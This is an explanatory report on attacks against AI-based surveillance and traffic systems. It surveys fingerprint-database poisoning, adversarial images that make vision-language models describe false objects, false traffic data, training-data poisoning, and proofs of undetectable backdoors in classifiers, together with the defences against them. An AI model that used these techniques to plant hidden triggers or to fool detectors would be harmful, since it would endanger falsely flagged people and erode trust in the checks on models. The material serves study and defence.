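Hooda and colleagues imagine an attack by a government that wants to see photographs taken at a particular place, perhaps because it suspects that a journalist meets sources there. The government has fingerprints that match pictures of that place added to the database. A person who checks new entries might not notice, because an illegal image can be altered so that it looks much the same but has the fingerprint of a hotel room photograph. If someone then photographs the room, the picture may be flagged, decrypted and passed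 on, although it shows nothing illegal.

Hooda and colleagues tested the idea with ordinary pictures instead of illegal ones. They built a database of 500,000 fingerprints and added about 1,000 more, or 0.2% of the original number. They tried two kinds of fingerprint on photographs of four tourist sites and two rooms.

| | Fingerprint from a learned model | Fingerprint from a fixed formula |
|---|---|---|
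| Photographs of the chosen place flagged, average | 36.2% | 23.7% |
| Photographs of the chosen place flagged, best case | 61% | 31% |
| Harmless photographs of other scenes flagged, before | 0.412% | 0.218% |
| Harmless photographs of other scenes flagged, after | 0.474% | 0.267% |

Hooda and colleagues summarize the result as more than 30%, but on average only the learned fingerprint exceeded that figure. The fixed formula, which companies already use to scan images on their servers, had a noticeably lower rate. Planting more entries helped the attacker; in one comparison, 500 entries caught 15% of the photographs and 5,000 caught 53%. Changes to a room that the attacker hadn't seen, such as moved furniture or different lighting, lowered the rate from 57% to about a third.

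The last two rows of the table show why the company running the system might not notice. For every million harmless photographs of other places, the planted entries would add about 500 or 600 false matches to the 2,000 to 4,000 that happen anyway. Someone who watched only the total could easily attribute the increase to chance or to a change in what people were photographing. But for people who took pictures in the chosen room, the risk of a false match would rise from under 1% to as much as 61%.

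This is much like planting a number plate on a hot list, as the sheriff's deputy in Florida did. But a colleague can read a plate and ask why it is on the list, while someone checking a fingerprint learns nothing from it. The database of illegal images is also secret for good reasons, so few outsiders could inspect it.

Stricter matching would make this attack harder and protect the people in the room, but it would also let more altered copies of illegal images through. If the software accepts larger differences between fingerprints, it catches more of these copies, but each planted entry also matches more photographs of the chosen place. In most of the settings that Hooda and colleagues tried, the second effect grew faster than the first. Police face a similar trade-off when they decide whether to accept alerts on partial number plates.

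## Experiments with altered images and scenes

An attacker who can't reach a classifier's training data may still be able to change what the camera captures. Unlike poisoning, which moves the classifier's decision boundary, altering an input moves one picture across the existing boundary. Because the model hasn't changed, tests on a reference set don't detect the attack, and the errors stop once the altered object or image is gone.

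### How small changes add up

The invented detector from the poisoning example gave a typical harmless picture a score of 2 and raised an alarm at 5. Suppose it calculates this score by multiplying each number in the picture by a weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 such numbers. Each is a brightness between 0 and 1, which an ordinary image file stores in steps of 1/255. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the brightness by one step wherever the weight is positive and lower it by one step wherever the weight is negative, so that each change increases the score. If the weights have an average size of 0.0051, the total increase is 150,528 × 0.0051 / 255 ≈ 3, which raises the picture's score from 2 to 5.

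A person wouldn't notice a change of one step. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01, so ordinary camera noise is far less of a problem. Real classifiers are more complicated, but according to earlier research summarized in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026), they behave enough like weighted sums for a similar approach to work.

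### Turning a harmless object into a threat

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes the clearest experiment in which a classifier mistook a harmless object for a threat. The researchers 3D-printed a plastic turtle with an altered colour pattern and photographed it from many viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognized a turtle in only 2. It recognized an unaltered print every time. The researchers had full access to the classifier and chose "rifle" at random. They also made a baseball that the classifier labelled as espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

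Earlier altered pictures often stopped working when the angle or the light changed. Athalye and colleagues therefore searched for a pattern that worked on average over many simulated views. In simplified form, they looked for the altered pattern x′ that maximizes

average over t of log P(target label | t(x′))

where t is a random combination of viewpoint, distance, lighting and camera noise. They also limited how far the pattern could depart from the original. The wider the range of views, the larger the change to the pattern has to be, and the easier it is for a person to see.

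Other researchers have made detectors report objects that don't exist. *APRICOT* (2019) is a collection of 1,011 indoor and outdoor photographs of 60 printed patches designed to cause such errors in three detectors. Unlike a backdoor trigger, such a patch works on a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Schönborn (2020) generated logo-like images that detectors mistook for objects they were trained to find. The images also fooled detectors other than the one used to create them and worked in the physical world.

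A patch could help an attacker frame a stranger, because it could hang on a wall and wouldn't have to touch the victim. It might not work on a system like Omnilert's, though, because the falsely detected gun would have to appear close to the victim's body in several video frames.

Far more researchers have studied how to hide people from cameras than how to trigger false detections. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), a person detector missed someone holding a small printed board in front of their body. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) lists about 20 works on hiding people from ordinary or thermal cameras, but cites only two for attacks that flood a system with false detections. The review leaves out APRICOT and Schönborn's study, but a few additions would not change the balance much.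 None of these experiments made a weapon detector report a gun on an unarmed person in front of a working security camera.

#### Ordinary surveillance footage that scores as abnormal

In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) attacked software that scores how abnormal each frame of a surveillance video looks. They raised the scores of normal frames and lowered the scores of frames showing accidents, violence or other unusual events. They measured the effect with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 50% for guessing. Across five video collections, the attack reduced the AUROC of seven detectors from between 80% and 99% to between 0% and 12%, so the software usually rated normal frames as more abnormal than frames showing real incidents.

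This result doesn't show how many false alarms an attacker could cause, because the attack pushed the two kinds of frame in opposite directions at once. The attackers also had full access to the detectors. They changed each brightness value by at most half a step, which is less than an ordinary video file can store. To attack a working system this way, they would probably have to alter the numbers inside it after it had decoded the video.

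### Models that describe a scene in words

A newer approach is to show footage to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures in ordinary words. *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score* (2026) includes a prompt telling the model to act as a security analyst and say whether a series of frames shows an "anomalous, suspicious, violent, criminal, or dangerous event". Another prompt covers only anomalies such as violence, crime or danger. An operator could widen what counts as a threat by adding the word "suspicious" to a prompt, without retraining the model.

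These models use a vision encoder to turn a picture into lists of numbers and a language model to turn those numbers into text. An attacker can alter one picture until the encoder gives it nearly the same numbers as a very different picture. The language model then describes the second picture, although a person still sees the first.

#### A tank described as an ambulance

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) used this method to make a model describe a military tank as an ambulance, disguising a threat as something harmless. The method could in principle make a model describe an ambulance as a tank, but they don't report testing this.

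The attack was tested on four fairly small open models, using 1,000 random pairs of unrelated images and full access to each model's vision encoder. With changes of up to about 13 steps, Granite-Vision described 41% of the pictures as the chosen target, FastVLM 26%, Qwen2.5-VL 9% and Phi-3.5-Vision 2%. Larger changes raised Qwen's figure to 25% but made little difference to Phi's. Making a model describe a picture wrongly in *any* way was much easier, and worked at least 93% of the time on all four. That is less useful for causing a false alarm, since most wrong descriptions would not mention a threat.

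Zini and colleagues did not test whether a picture altered to deceive one model also deceives others, and left that to future work. They expect such a picture to deceive any system that uses the same vision encoder.

#### Changes of one to four steps

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, needed much smaller changes. They matched the two pictures region by region instead of comparing only the overall result, and they had full access to the models they attacked, Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the false object, confirmed that it was there, and denied that the real object was there. For 469 pairs of images on Qwen3-VL, they found:

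| Largest change to any brightness value | Complete replacement | Model answers "yes" when asked if the false object is there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 8.7% | 35.0% |
| 4 steps | 38.2% | 80.6% |
| 8 steps | 64.4% | 98.3% |

The last column matters more for false alarms, because a camera system that prompts a model with "Is there a gun?" would raise an alert if the output was yes, even if the model also identified the umbrella that was really there. On video, a change of a single step produced complete replacement in 36% of 128 pairs, and the model confirmed the false content in 70%.

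The result for Qwen2.5-VL suggests that the lower success rates in the tank study partly reflect a weaker attack. Zhang and colleagues achieved complete replacement in 33% of images with changes of 4 steps, whereas Zini and colleagues succeeded in 9% with 13 steps and an easier test. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different images and perhaps different sizes of the model. Still, Phi's 2% isn't good evidence that Phi is safe.

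When the replacement was incomplete, the model often merged the two scenes into one plausible story. Even in one of the complete replacements, where the model described a cat instead of a dog, it put the cat on the real picture's sunlit stone steps. A false report of a gun could similarly include accurate details of the school corridor, which might make it more convincing to someone who read only the text.

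Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their changes survive compression or work on other models. The video attack altered only the frames the model would sample, so it could fail if the system picked different ones.

#### Models that the attacker can't inspect

Some attacks carry over to commercial models whose inner workings are secret. The attacker alters a picture using several open models as stand-ins, then submits it to the closed one. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved an earlier method that compared small, randomly chosen parts of the altered picture and a target picture. In that method, shifting a part slightly almost completely changed which pixels were altered. Averaging over many parts gave steadier results, and success rose from 40% to 60% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on its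 GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 85% to 97% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average of 67% on five other commercial models, each tested on 1,000 pairs of images. Zhang and colleagues point out that studies of targeted attacks usually count how much of the false scene appears in the answer, so a description that mixes the false scene with the real one can count as a success. A mixed description may still be enough for someone trying to cause a false alarm.

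These rates are for image files, and using such an attack on a security camera would require breaking into its video feed. But an attacker who could do that could also paste in a picture of a real gun, which would deceive human reviewers as well as the software. Invisible changes make more sense if nobody looks at the picture before the police are called, or if the attacker wants to discredit the software by making the alert look like an obvious mistake.

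### Words in the scene

Text in a scene can also mislead a model, and this requires no access to the model or invisible changes. In 2021, researchers showed that a misleading label on an object could outweigh the object's appearance, according to the short history in *QuISE* (2026). Later studies used text that blends into the scene or that the model treats as an instruction.

SCAM is the largest collection of real photographs for testing whether text in a scene misleads a model. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, reports that 99 vision-language models lost an average of 26% of their accuracy on it. Text added by computer had much the same effect as real handwriting, so digital tests seem to be a better guide to real-world effects for text than for invisible changes.

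*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces the problem to parts of a widely used type of vision encoder that respond more to the meaning of written words than to what the picture shows. Suppressing these parts made the models more accurate without retraining.

The same weakness could cause accidental false alarms, for example if a student walked past a camera in a T-shirt showing a band name that contains the word "guns". A reviewer who looked at the picture would understand this mistake at once, but would have no idea what had gone wrong if the picture had been changed invisibly.

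### From image files to real cameras

Kalidasu and Ganapathy measured how much less successful an attack is in the physical world than on a computer. They designed a printed border that surrounds a car's number plate without covering any of it, and tested it on fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader to which they had full access. One version was meant to stop the software from reading the plate correctly, and another to make it read a particular false number.

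| | Border added digitally | Printed border, all conditions | Printed border, best light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in correct readings (first version) | 72.5% | 49.2% | 60.0% (full sun) |
| Plate read as the chosen false number (second version) | 15.9% | 13.8% | 17.8% (dusk) |

Both versions depended heavily on lighting and did badly at night with a camera flash, which lit up the reflective plate but not the border. The first version backfired, raising correct readings by 35%, apparently because it helped the software find the plate.

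The researchers took most of their photographs from 1.5 to 15 metres away and up to 6 metres to either side. Even without a border, the plate reader made more mistakes at greater distances, but the viewing angle had little effect. Adding the border did not make the effect of distance or angle much stronger, so the attack worked about as well from the side as from straight ahead.

Attack success rates do not always fall sharply in the physical world. Athalye and colleagues averaged 83% with 200 simulated objects. The printed turtle came close to that average at 82%, but the baseball reached only 59%. Two objects are too few to show what is typical.

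A false reading could harm an innocent driver if a plate reader mistook another car's plate for theirs. The false number in the experiment differed from the real one by only two characters, so the attacker might need a plate very similar to the victim's. An officer or dispatcher could also catch the error by comparing the photograph with the reading, as Roseville's dispatchers do. Software that looks for suspicious travel patterns may pose the greater risk, because it could add the false sightings to the victim's history without anyone checking the photographs. Kalidasu and Ganapathy chose not to test their border on commercial plate readers to avoid helping real attackers.

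Dela Cruz and colleagues describe five stages of testing for attacks on surveillance systems. The first stage is digital, the second uses printed or worn objects at short range, the third varies the distance and camera, the fourth measures success over many frames, and the fifth tests systems that combine ordinary and thermal cameras. Most papers cover only the early stages. By this standard, the plate experiment reaches the third stage, while the attacks on vision-language models by Zini, Zhang and Zhao and their colleagues are at the first.

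### Defences against altered images

One defence is to look for signs that someone has altered a picture. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) compare each picture with 70 general descriptions of things such as animals, vehicles and people. They measure how well each description fits, whether related descriptions get similar scores, and how much the scores change when they shift or blur the picture slightly. A small classifier then uses these measurements to classify the picture as genuine or altered.

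The classifier's AUROC was between 91% and almost 100% when it was trained and tested on the same type of attack, and between 90% and almost 100% on types of attack that were not in its training data. Attackers who knew about the defence and designed their pictures to get past it reduced the average to 79% on one collection of images and 84% on another. Older methods scored 65–75% under the same conditions.

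Even without such attackers, false alarms would be a problem. In one test, the classifier caught 93% of altered pictures but wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones. On the hypothetical network with a million sightings a day, that error rate would produce about 50,000 false warnings of tampering a day. The check is also slow. A powerful processor can check about 34 pictures per second, so checking one frame per second from 7,000 cameras would take about 200 of them.

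An operator worried only about false alarms could avoid most of this by checking just the pictures that trigger an alert. With about 100 alerts a day, the check would take a few seconds and wrongly flag about five. Staff would still have to review the flagged alerts, because one could show a real gun. Checking only alerts would not help against an attacker who wants to hide a gun, since there would be no alert to check.

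Another defence is to train the model on altered examples. Nafez and colleagues did this with their own video detector, which kept an AUROC of 76–87% under the attack that had reduced the others to 12% or less. Two stronger attacks, tried on three collections, lowered it to 72–75%. On unaltered video, however, it scored 2 to 9 percentage points below the best of the other detectors, so an operator would see more everyday mistakes even if nobody ever attacked the system.

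The protection also covers only small changes. Nafez and colleagues trained their detector to withstand changes of half a step. When they tried training with changes of one or two steps, its performance on ordinary video fell almost to chance. Zhang and colleagues' attack on video used changes of a full step, though it targeted a different kind of model.

A third approach is to examine many frames together, since small changes are easier to detect in a group than in a single picture. *USAD* (2026) reports that such a test, based on statistics, detected 81.5% of altered video clips with no false alarms. The test needs clean video of similar content for comparison. A fixed camera in a school corridor can provide plenty of it, as long as the operator can be sure that nobody has altered the older footage.

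## Simulations of traffic controllers fed false data

False data can also mislead the software that times traffic lights or predicts congestion. The software typically treats normal traffic as a jam, causing delays or unnecessary diversions. This is less serious than pointing a gun at a student, unless the delay holds up an ambulance. Researchers have mostly studied these attacks in simulators, where they can run the same traffic with and without the false data.

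### From a sensor reading to a green light

The Federal Highway Administration describes two ways for signals to respond to traffic. Some systems match sensor data against stored patterns and pick a preset plan, which takes about 15 minutes. Others change the length of each green and the delay between greens at successive junctions almost every cycle, and need at least one sensor on every stretch of road between junctions.

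Newer controllers learn their timing by trial and error in a simulator. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) studies one that runs a single junction. The controller receives the queue length in each of eight lanes and how long the first car in each has waited. Every ten seconds it picks one of eight phases, which are combinations of green lights that don't bring vehicles into conflict. In training, it was rewarded when queues and waiting times fell.

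A traffic controller can get its data from roadside sensors or from radio messages that vehicles send to the junction. It has no other information about the road. If the data falsely indicate a long queue on an empty approach, the controller will probably turn that light green while real cars wait elsewhere.

### False queues at a junction in Cologne

Saleh and colleagues tested the effect of false traffic reports in the simulator SUMO, using a model of a real junction in Cologne. A single source sent reports that exaggerated the queues in both lanes of one approach, while the data from the other three approaches was accurate.

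| Signal control | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Learned controller, accurate data | 5.3 seconds |
| Learned controller, up to 10 false vehicles per lane | 15.4 seconds |
| Learned controller, up to 20 false vehicles per lane | 27.2 seconds |
| Fixed timing | 38.9 seconds |

Drivers on the other three approaches suffered almost all the delay. In the weaker attack, their average wait rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the average wait on the approach with the false reports fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds. A selfish driver could therefore use such an attack to get through the junction faster.

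The attack required no knowledge of how the controller worked. Always reporting the longest possible queue did at least as much damage as sending reports designed using a copy of the controller, so keeping its design secret would offer little protection. However, Saleh and colleagues assume that one source can control the whole report for its approach. They don't claim that a single car could pose as 20. The controller in the table was also more vulnerable than most. When the researchers repeated the weaker attack on five others trained in the same way, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds.

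Even under the stronger attack, the learned controller kept waits shorter than fixed timing did. In this simulation, an operator who suspected false data and switched to the fixed plan would have lengthened delays, although switching to a better fixed plan might not have.

Saleh and colleagues suggest checking whether a reported queue has grown faster than is physically possible, but they did not test this. A lane of moving traffic carries very roughly one car every two seconds, so about five cars could join a queue in ten seconds, and a sudden jump of 20 would be suspicious. The check would miss a false queue that grew at a plausible rate.

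### A mild slowdown forecast as a jam

Navigation services and signal systems also use forecasts of traffic speed. A forecaster uses recent readings from sensors across a road network to predict later readings. Many forecasters link each sensor to its neighbours, because a jam at one sensor often soon affects traffic at those nearby.

Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, tested five forecasters on three sets of recorded traffic data. In one example, Zhang falsified the data at five sensors along a motorway and at those next to them, in a network of 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. The readings fell only from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which looked like the start of a slowdown, but the forecast dropped to 31 mph. The real traffic kept moving at 68.1 mph.

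| | Speed | Time to drive five miles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 68.1 mph | 4.4 minutes | – |
| Forecast, no defence | 31 mph | 9.7 minutes | 120% |
| Forecast, model trained on this attack | 53.9 mph | 5.6 minutes | 26% |
| Forecast, with a check on neighbouring sensors added | 60.3 mph | 5.0 minutes | 13% |

Zhang gives the 26% figure and considers it enough to trigger rerouting. The other times can be calculated from the speeds. Without any defence, the predicted journey time would more than double.

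The forecast fell much further than the readings, presumably because the model had learned that real jams often begin with a smooth slowdown across several sensors. The simulated attacker also had full access to the model and could choose the readings that would distort the forecast most. An ordinary slowdown of 10 mph would usually have a smaller effect.

Training the forecaster on the new attack reduced its average error on the affected stretch from 41.1 to 14.3 mph, but a model that learned to ignore every slowdown of this kind would also ignore the early signs of real jams. Training the same forecaster on an older type of attack, which makes small changes that need not look like a jam, reduced the error only to 39.7 mph.

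As with Dahme's misclassified trucks, an operator who looked only at overall accuracy could miss the problem, because an error of 40 mph at five sensors adds only about 0.6 mph to the average error across 325. Zhang criticizes earlier research for relying on such averages, including *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022), which altered only some of a city's sensors. In real use, the operator would also have trouble checking the forecast, because the readings needed to check it would come from the same corrupted sensors.

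### Comparing a sensor with its neighbours

Zhang's defence compares each sensor's reading with readings from upstream and downstream, and with how the speed has changed over time. It gives every sensor a suspicion score and passes the score to the forecaster along with the original reading, so the forecaster can give a suspicious reading less weight without discarding it.

Neighbouring sensors help because a real jam affects more than one place, with cars queuing behind it and traffic thinning out beyond it. Suppose a much simpler check compares each sensor's reading with the average of its two neighbours' readings. In this invented example, the sensor just beyond each end of the stretch reads the same as the last sensor inside it.

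| Situation | Speeds at five sensors, in the direction of travel (mph) | Largest gap between a sensor and its neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| One false reading | 68, 68, 58, 68, 68 | 10 mph |
| Three false readings | 68, 58, 58, 58, 68 | 5 mph |
| Real crash after the third sensor | 20, 20, 20, 68, 68 | 24 mph |

If the check raised an alarm at a gap of 8 mph, it would catch the single false reading, miss the three false ones and mistake the crash for an attack. The last error could be the most harmful, because the system might then ignore a real emergency.

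Zhang's check is much better than this. It flagged the false slowdown in the Bay Area even though adjacent sensors were also corrupted, partly because the speeds had changed too smoothly. Across the tests, it flagged 62–100% of attacks and none of the slowest quarter of genuine readings. But much of that slow traffic was probably ordinary rush-hour congestion, which builds up gradually, so the result is weak evidence of how the check would treat sudden crashes. Zhang acknowledges that it could mistake a real event for an attack.

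Even with the check, the errors grew as the attack spread. For one forecaster on the Bay Area data, the average error with the check was 12.6 mph when the false data reached only the nearest neighbours, and 32.8 mph when they extended two sensors further. Without the check, the errors were 13.7 and 34.8 mph, so the check reduced the error by only 2 mph against the widest attack. Zhang emphasizes that the benefit grows as the attack widens. This was true throughout for the other two combinations of forecaster and data in that test, but for this one the benefit rose from 1.1 to 3.3 mph and then fell to 2.

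Adding the check improved on training alone in 13 of 15 combinations. It made no difference in one and slightly increased the error in the other. Both exceptions used data from Los Angeles, the noisiest of the three networks.

### Rain that looks like an attack

Real changes in traffic can also cause errors in a check that compares sensor data with a prediction. Ghosh and Roy (2025), in *Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns*, simulated a kilometre of motorway with a ramp meter, a traffic light that limits how many cars join from a slip road. A central system sends the meter a command to use its setting for rain, light traffic or heavy traffic. The simulated attacks interfered with this command.

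Ghosh and Roy's check predicts how much traffic should leave the stretch if the meter follows the correct command, and compares this with what a sensor measures. When it starts to rain, drivers slow down and leave bigger gaps. The central system can take up to 40 seconds to detect this change, and during that time a prediction for dry weather would be wrong even if nobody had interfered. The check therefore makes three predictions at once, one for each kind of traffic, and raises an alarm only if none of them fits.

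The check took up to 8 seconds to detect an attack that stopped the meter from switching to its rain setting, and up to 50 seconds to detect one in which a false command made the meter stop releasing cars during heavy traffic. A crash could still cause a false alarm, because none of the three predictions covers crashes. More predictions would help, but they would also give an attacker more chances to produce traffic that matched one.

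### How false travel times create real jams

Navigation apps are vulnerable to false reports from phones, as Weckert's handcart in Berlin showed. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, simulated the effect on a whole network. They calculated the time a car needs for a stretch of road with a standard formula:

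travel time = f × (1 + b × (n/c)ᵖ)

Here f is the time on an empty road, n is the number of cars, c is the road's capacity, and b and p determine how quickly congestion slows the traffic. At each junction, the simulated drivers usually choose the route with the shortest reported time. The probability that they choose a route with reported time C is proportional to e^(−θC), where a larger θ means they follow the app more strictly.

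Suppose one route takes 10 minutes and another takes 12, and θ is 0.5 per minute. About 73% of drivers choose the first route. If false data add 5 minutes to the first route's reported time, 18% choose it. The share on the second route triples, from 27% to 82%, and this shift may cause a real jam there. If it does, a detector has to separate the false data from the real congestion they caused.

Eghtesad and colleagues trained an attacker and a detector against each other, mainly on a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 stretches of road. The two took turns learning to respond to the best mix of strategies the other had found so far. The researchers penalized the detector for false alarms, so it could not succeed by raising an alarm constantly. The detector kept total travel time within 38% of normal, even against an attacker that could see every vehicle. The researchers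 rate it 14% more robust than the best alternative they tried.

The real benefit could be smaller, because the simulated traffic was unrealistically regular. The number of cars making each journey varied by only 0.05%, so the detector had little chance to learn how a football match or a crash changes traffic. The simulation also ended the attack as soon as the detector raised a correct alarm. Eghtesad and colleagues suggest that a real system could fall back on trusted sensors or historical averages, but the averages would be misleading if there really had been a crash.

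### Repairing corrupted readings

A traffic control system still has to set the lights when its data is suspect. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the true state of the traffic and passes the estimate to the existing controller. The method uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. When a sensor fails, the method keeps the readings from the working sensors and fills in the rest based on recent traffic and the previous signal phase.

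They tested it in the simulator CityFlow on seven sets of traffic data from Jinan, Hangzhou and New York. Average travel time was lower than with RobustLight, an earlier repair method, by 6.77% under attack and 12.75% with missing sensors. The improvement over no defence was often larger. Results varied widely. The first two rows below show large improvements over RobustLight and the third shows a failure, each with a different signal controller.

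| Average travel time (seconds) | No repair | RobustLight | New method | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan, false data | 521 | 388 | 286 | 428 |
| Hangzhou, half the sensors missing | 868 | 825 | 395 | 496 |
| Jinan, half the sensors missing | 1,210 | 756 | 912 | 369 |

In all three cases, fixed timing was better than letting the controller use the corrupted data, and in the last case it was also far better than either repair method. In Cologne, the controller did better than fixed timing even with corrupted data, so whether an operator should switch off adaptive control seems to depend on the junctions, the controller and the kind of false data.

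Li and colleagues assume that a separate detector has already found the problem, and in their simulations they repair data they know to be corrupted. In practice, the detector would sometimes be wrong. If it flagged data from a real crash as false, the repair might replace accurate readings of the jam with more typical ones. The controller would then give too little green time to the road that needed it most.

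### Four altered training examples

The attacks so far changed the data that a working system received. In *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead poisoned the training data of a classifier that predicts whether a car is about to change lanes. They used recorded vehicle movements from the US-101 motorway in California. The classifier uses a car's sideways speed and the gap in front of it. Before the poisoning, it gave the gap nearly twice as much weight as the speed.

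The aim was to make the two weights equal. Slight changes to four training examples were enough to do this, and they moved the decision boundary substantially. An older method, which the researchers used as a baseline, made slower progress and stopped early. Four examples could have this effect because the classifier, a support vector machine, bases its boundary mainly on the examples closest to it.

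Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model and all the training data. They did not simulate a road network, so they give no figure for how many cars the poisoned classifier would misjudge in traffic or how much delay it would cause.

### What the simulations leave out

Real traffic lights have safety rules that a learned controller can't override. Li and colleagues connected their system to roadside radars and a commercial signal controller at a real junction for just over nine hours. The learned software only recommended a phase, a separate computer checked that the recommendation was valid, and the commercial controller enforced the permitted phases and timings. With these limits, false data might cause long queues but should not turn conflicting lights green. The test did not include an attack, so it shows that the equipment can work together but not how much the rules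 would reduce delays from an attack.

Timing limits could considerably reduce the effects of false data. For example, if a signal has a maximum green time, a false queue can't keep one approach green indefinitely. The Cologne simulation covered a single junction, so it also left out the effects on neighbouring junctions. Their own data might show nothing unusual, or the disruption might spread through them.

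The simulations also leave out control-room operators, who could overrule a reported jam if they saw an empty road on camera. Drivers might ignore a diversion that made no sense. But many junctions have nobody watching them at a given moment, and an attack that adds ten seconds to each wait may never prompt a complaint. Operators are used to sensors failing for ordinary reasons, so they might send a technician to repair a detector when someone was actually sending false reports.

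## Mathematical proofs about hiding and finding changes in a model

An experiment can show that one detection method misses one backdoor, but a better method might still find it. Cryptographers have proved results that cover every practical method, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as most experts believe. They usually consider a customer who pays an outside firm to train a classifier and receives the finished model.

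The customer will probably test the model on labelled examples that the firm has never seen. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a backdoor affects one sighting in 100,000. A test of 10,000 random sightings would have only about a 10% chance of including an affected one (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095), and a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in an accurate classifier. The trainer keeps a secret key that lets her change any input very slightly so that the classifier gives the answer she wants. No efficient test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one without the key. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so a test with unlimited time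 might still succeed.

### From a password to a digital signature

A crude version of such a backdoor uses a password. The trainer adds a rule that reports a gun whenever the last binary digits of certain brightness values match the password, and otherwise leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. Changing a last digit alters the brightness by only one step, too little for anyone to see. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that anyone who reads the program can find the password, and anyone who learns the password can use it on every other picture.

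Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a digital signature. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a signature for a message, and a public key, which checks whether a signature fits a message. Knowing the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature. The altered classifier treats most of the picture as the message and a few last digits as a possible signature, then uses the public key to check whether they match. If they do, it gives the trainer's answer. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer.

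A common kind of signature has 512 binary digits, which would fit into the last digits of about 0.3% of the brightness values in a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels. The chance that an ordinary picture contains a valid signature by accident is practically zero.

A customer who can only submit pictures and read the answers would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the altered classifier and the original. Accuracy tests therefore give the same results for both. Seeing some triggered pictures doesn't help the customer make new ones, because each signature fits only its own picture. The method works on any classifier and needs no training data. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

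The proof doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can read the weights, the numbers that make up the model. An inspector might recognize the part that checks signatures, although she still couldn't produce a picture that triggers the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise this part, but they show that a network with only four layers can check signatures, so it could fit inside a larger network without adding layers.

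This backdoor is more useful to an attacker who can edit a file than to one who wants to frame a passer-by, because a camera adds noise to every picture and changing one digit of the message makes the signature invalid. The trainer could use error-correcting codes to tolerate some noise, but she would probably still need access to the video feed. A visible trigger such as a badge is more practical in a school corridor, though nobody has proved that a badge backdoor is undetectable.

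### When the customer can read the weights

For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even if the customer has all the weights and the training data. One of them uses a method called random Fourier features and classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

The training program picks the lists of numbers g₁ to gₘ and the offsets b₁ to bₘ at random, then learns the weights w₁ to wₘ from the data. A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure but picks "random" lists that contain a hidden pattern. Adding her secret key to any input then moves the value inside every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign. A total of 3 becomes about −3, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

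To notice the pattern, the customer would have to distinguish the trainer's lists from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The other network has a single hidden layer of a different type, and its backdoor relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that appears in only a few of many measurements.

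Both networks are much simpler than the object detectors that people have poisoned in laboratories, which have many layers and adjust nearly all their weights during training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. Unlike the signature backdoor, this backdoor uses the same key for every input, so anyone who sees one picture before and after the change can subtract one version from the other and recover the key.

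Further training by the customer may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers as before but standard training no longer changes it. A trainer can use this method to protect a signature backdoor. It is an open question whether the backdoors in the two simple networks can also survive further training.

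### Models that nobody can read

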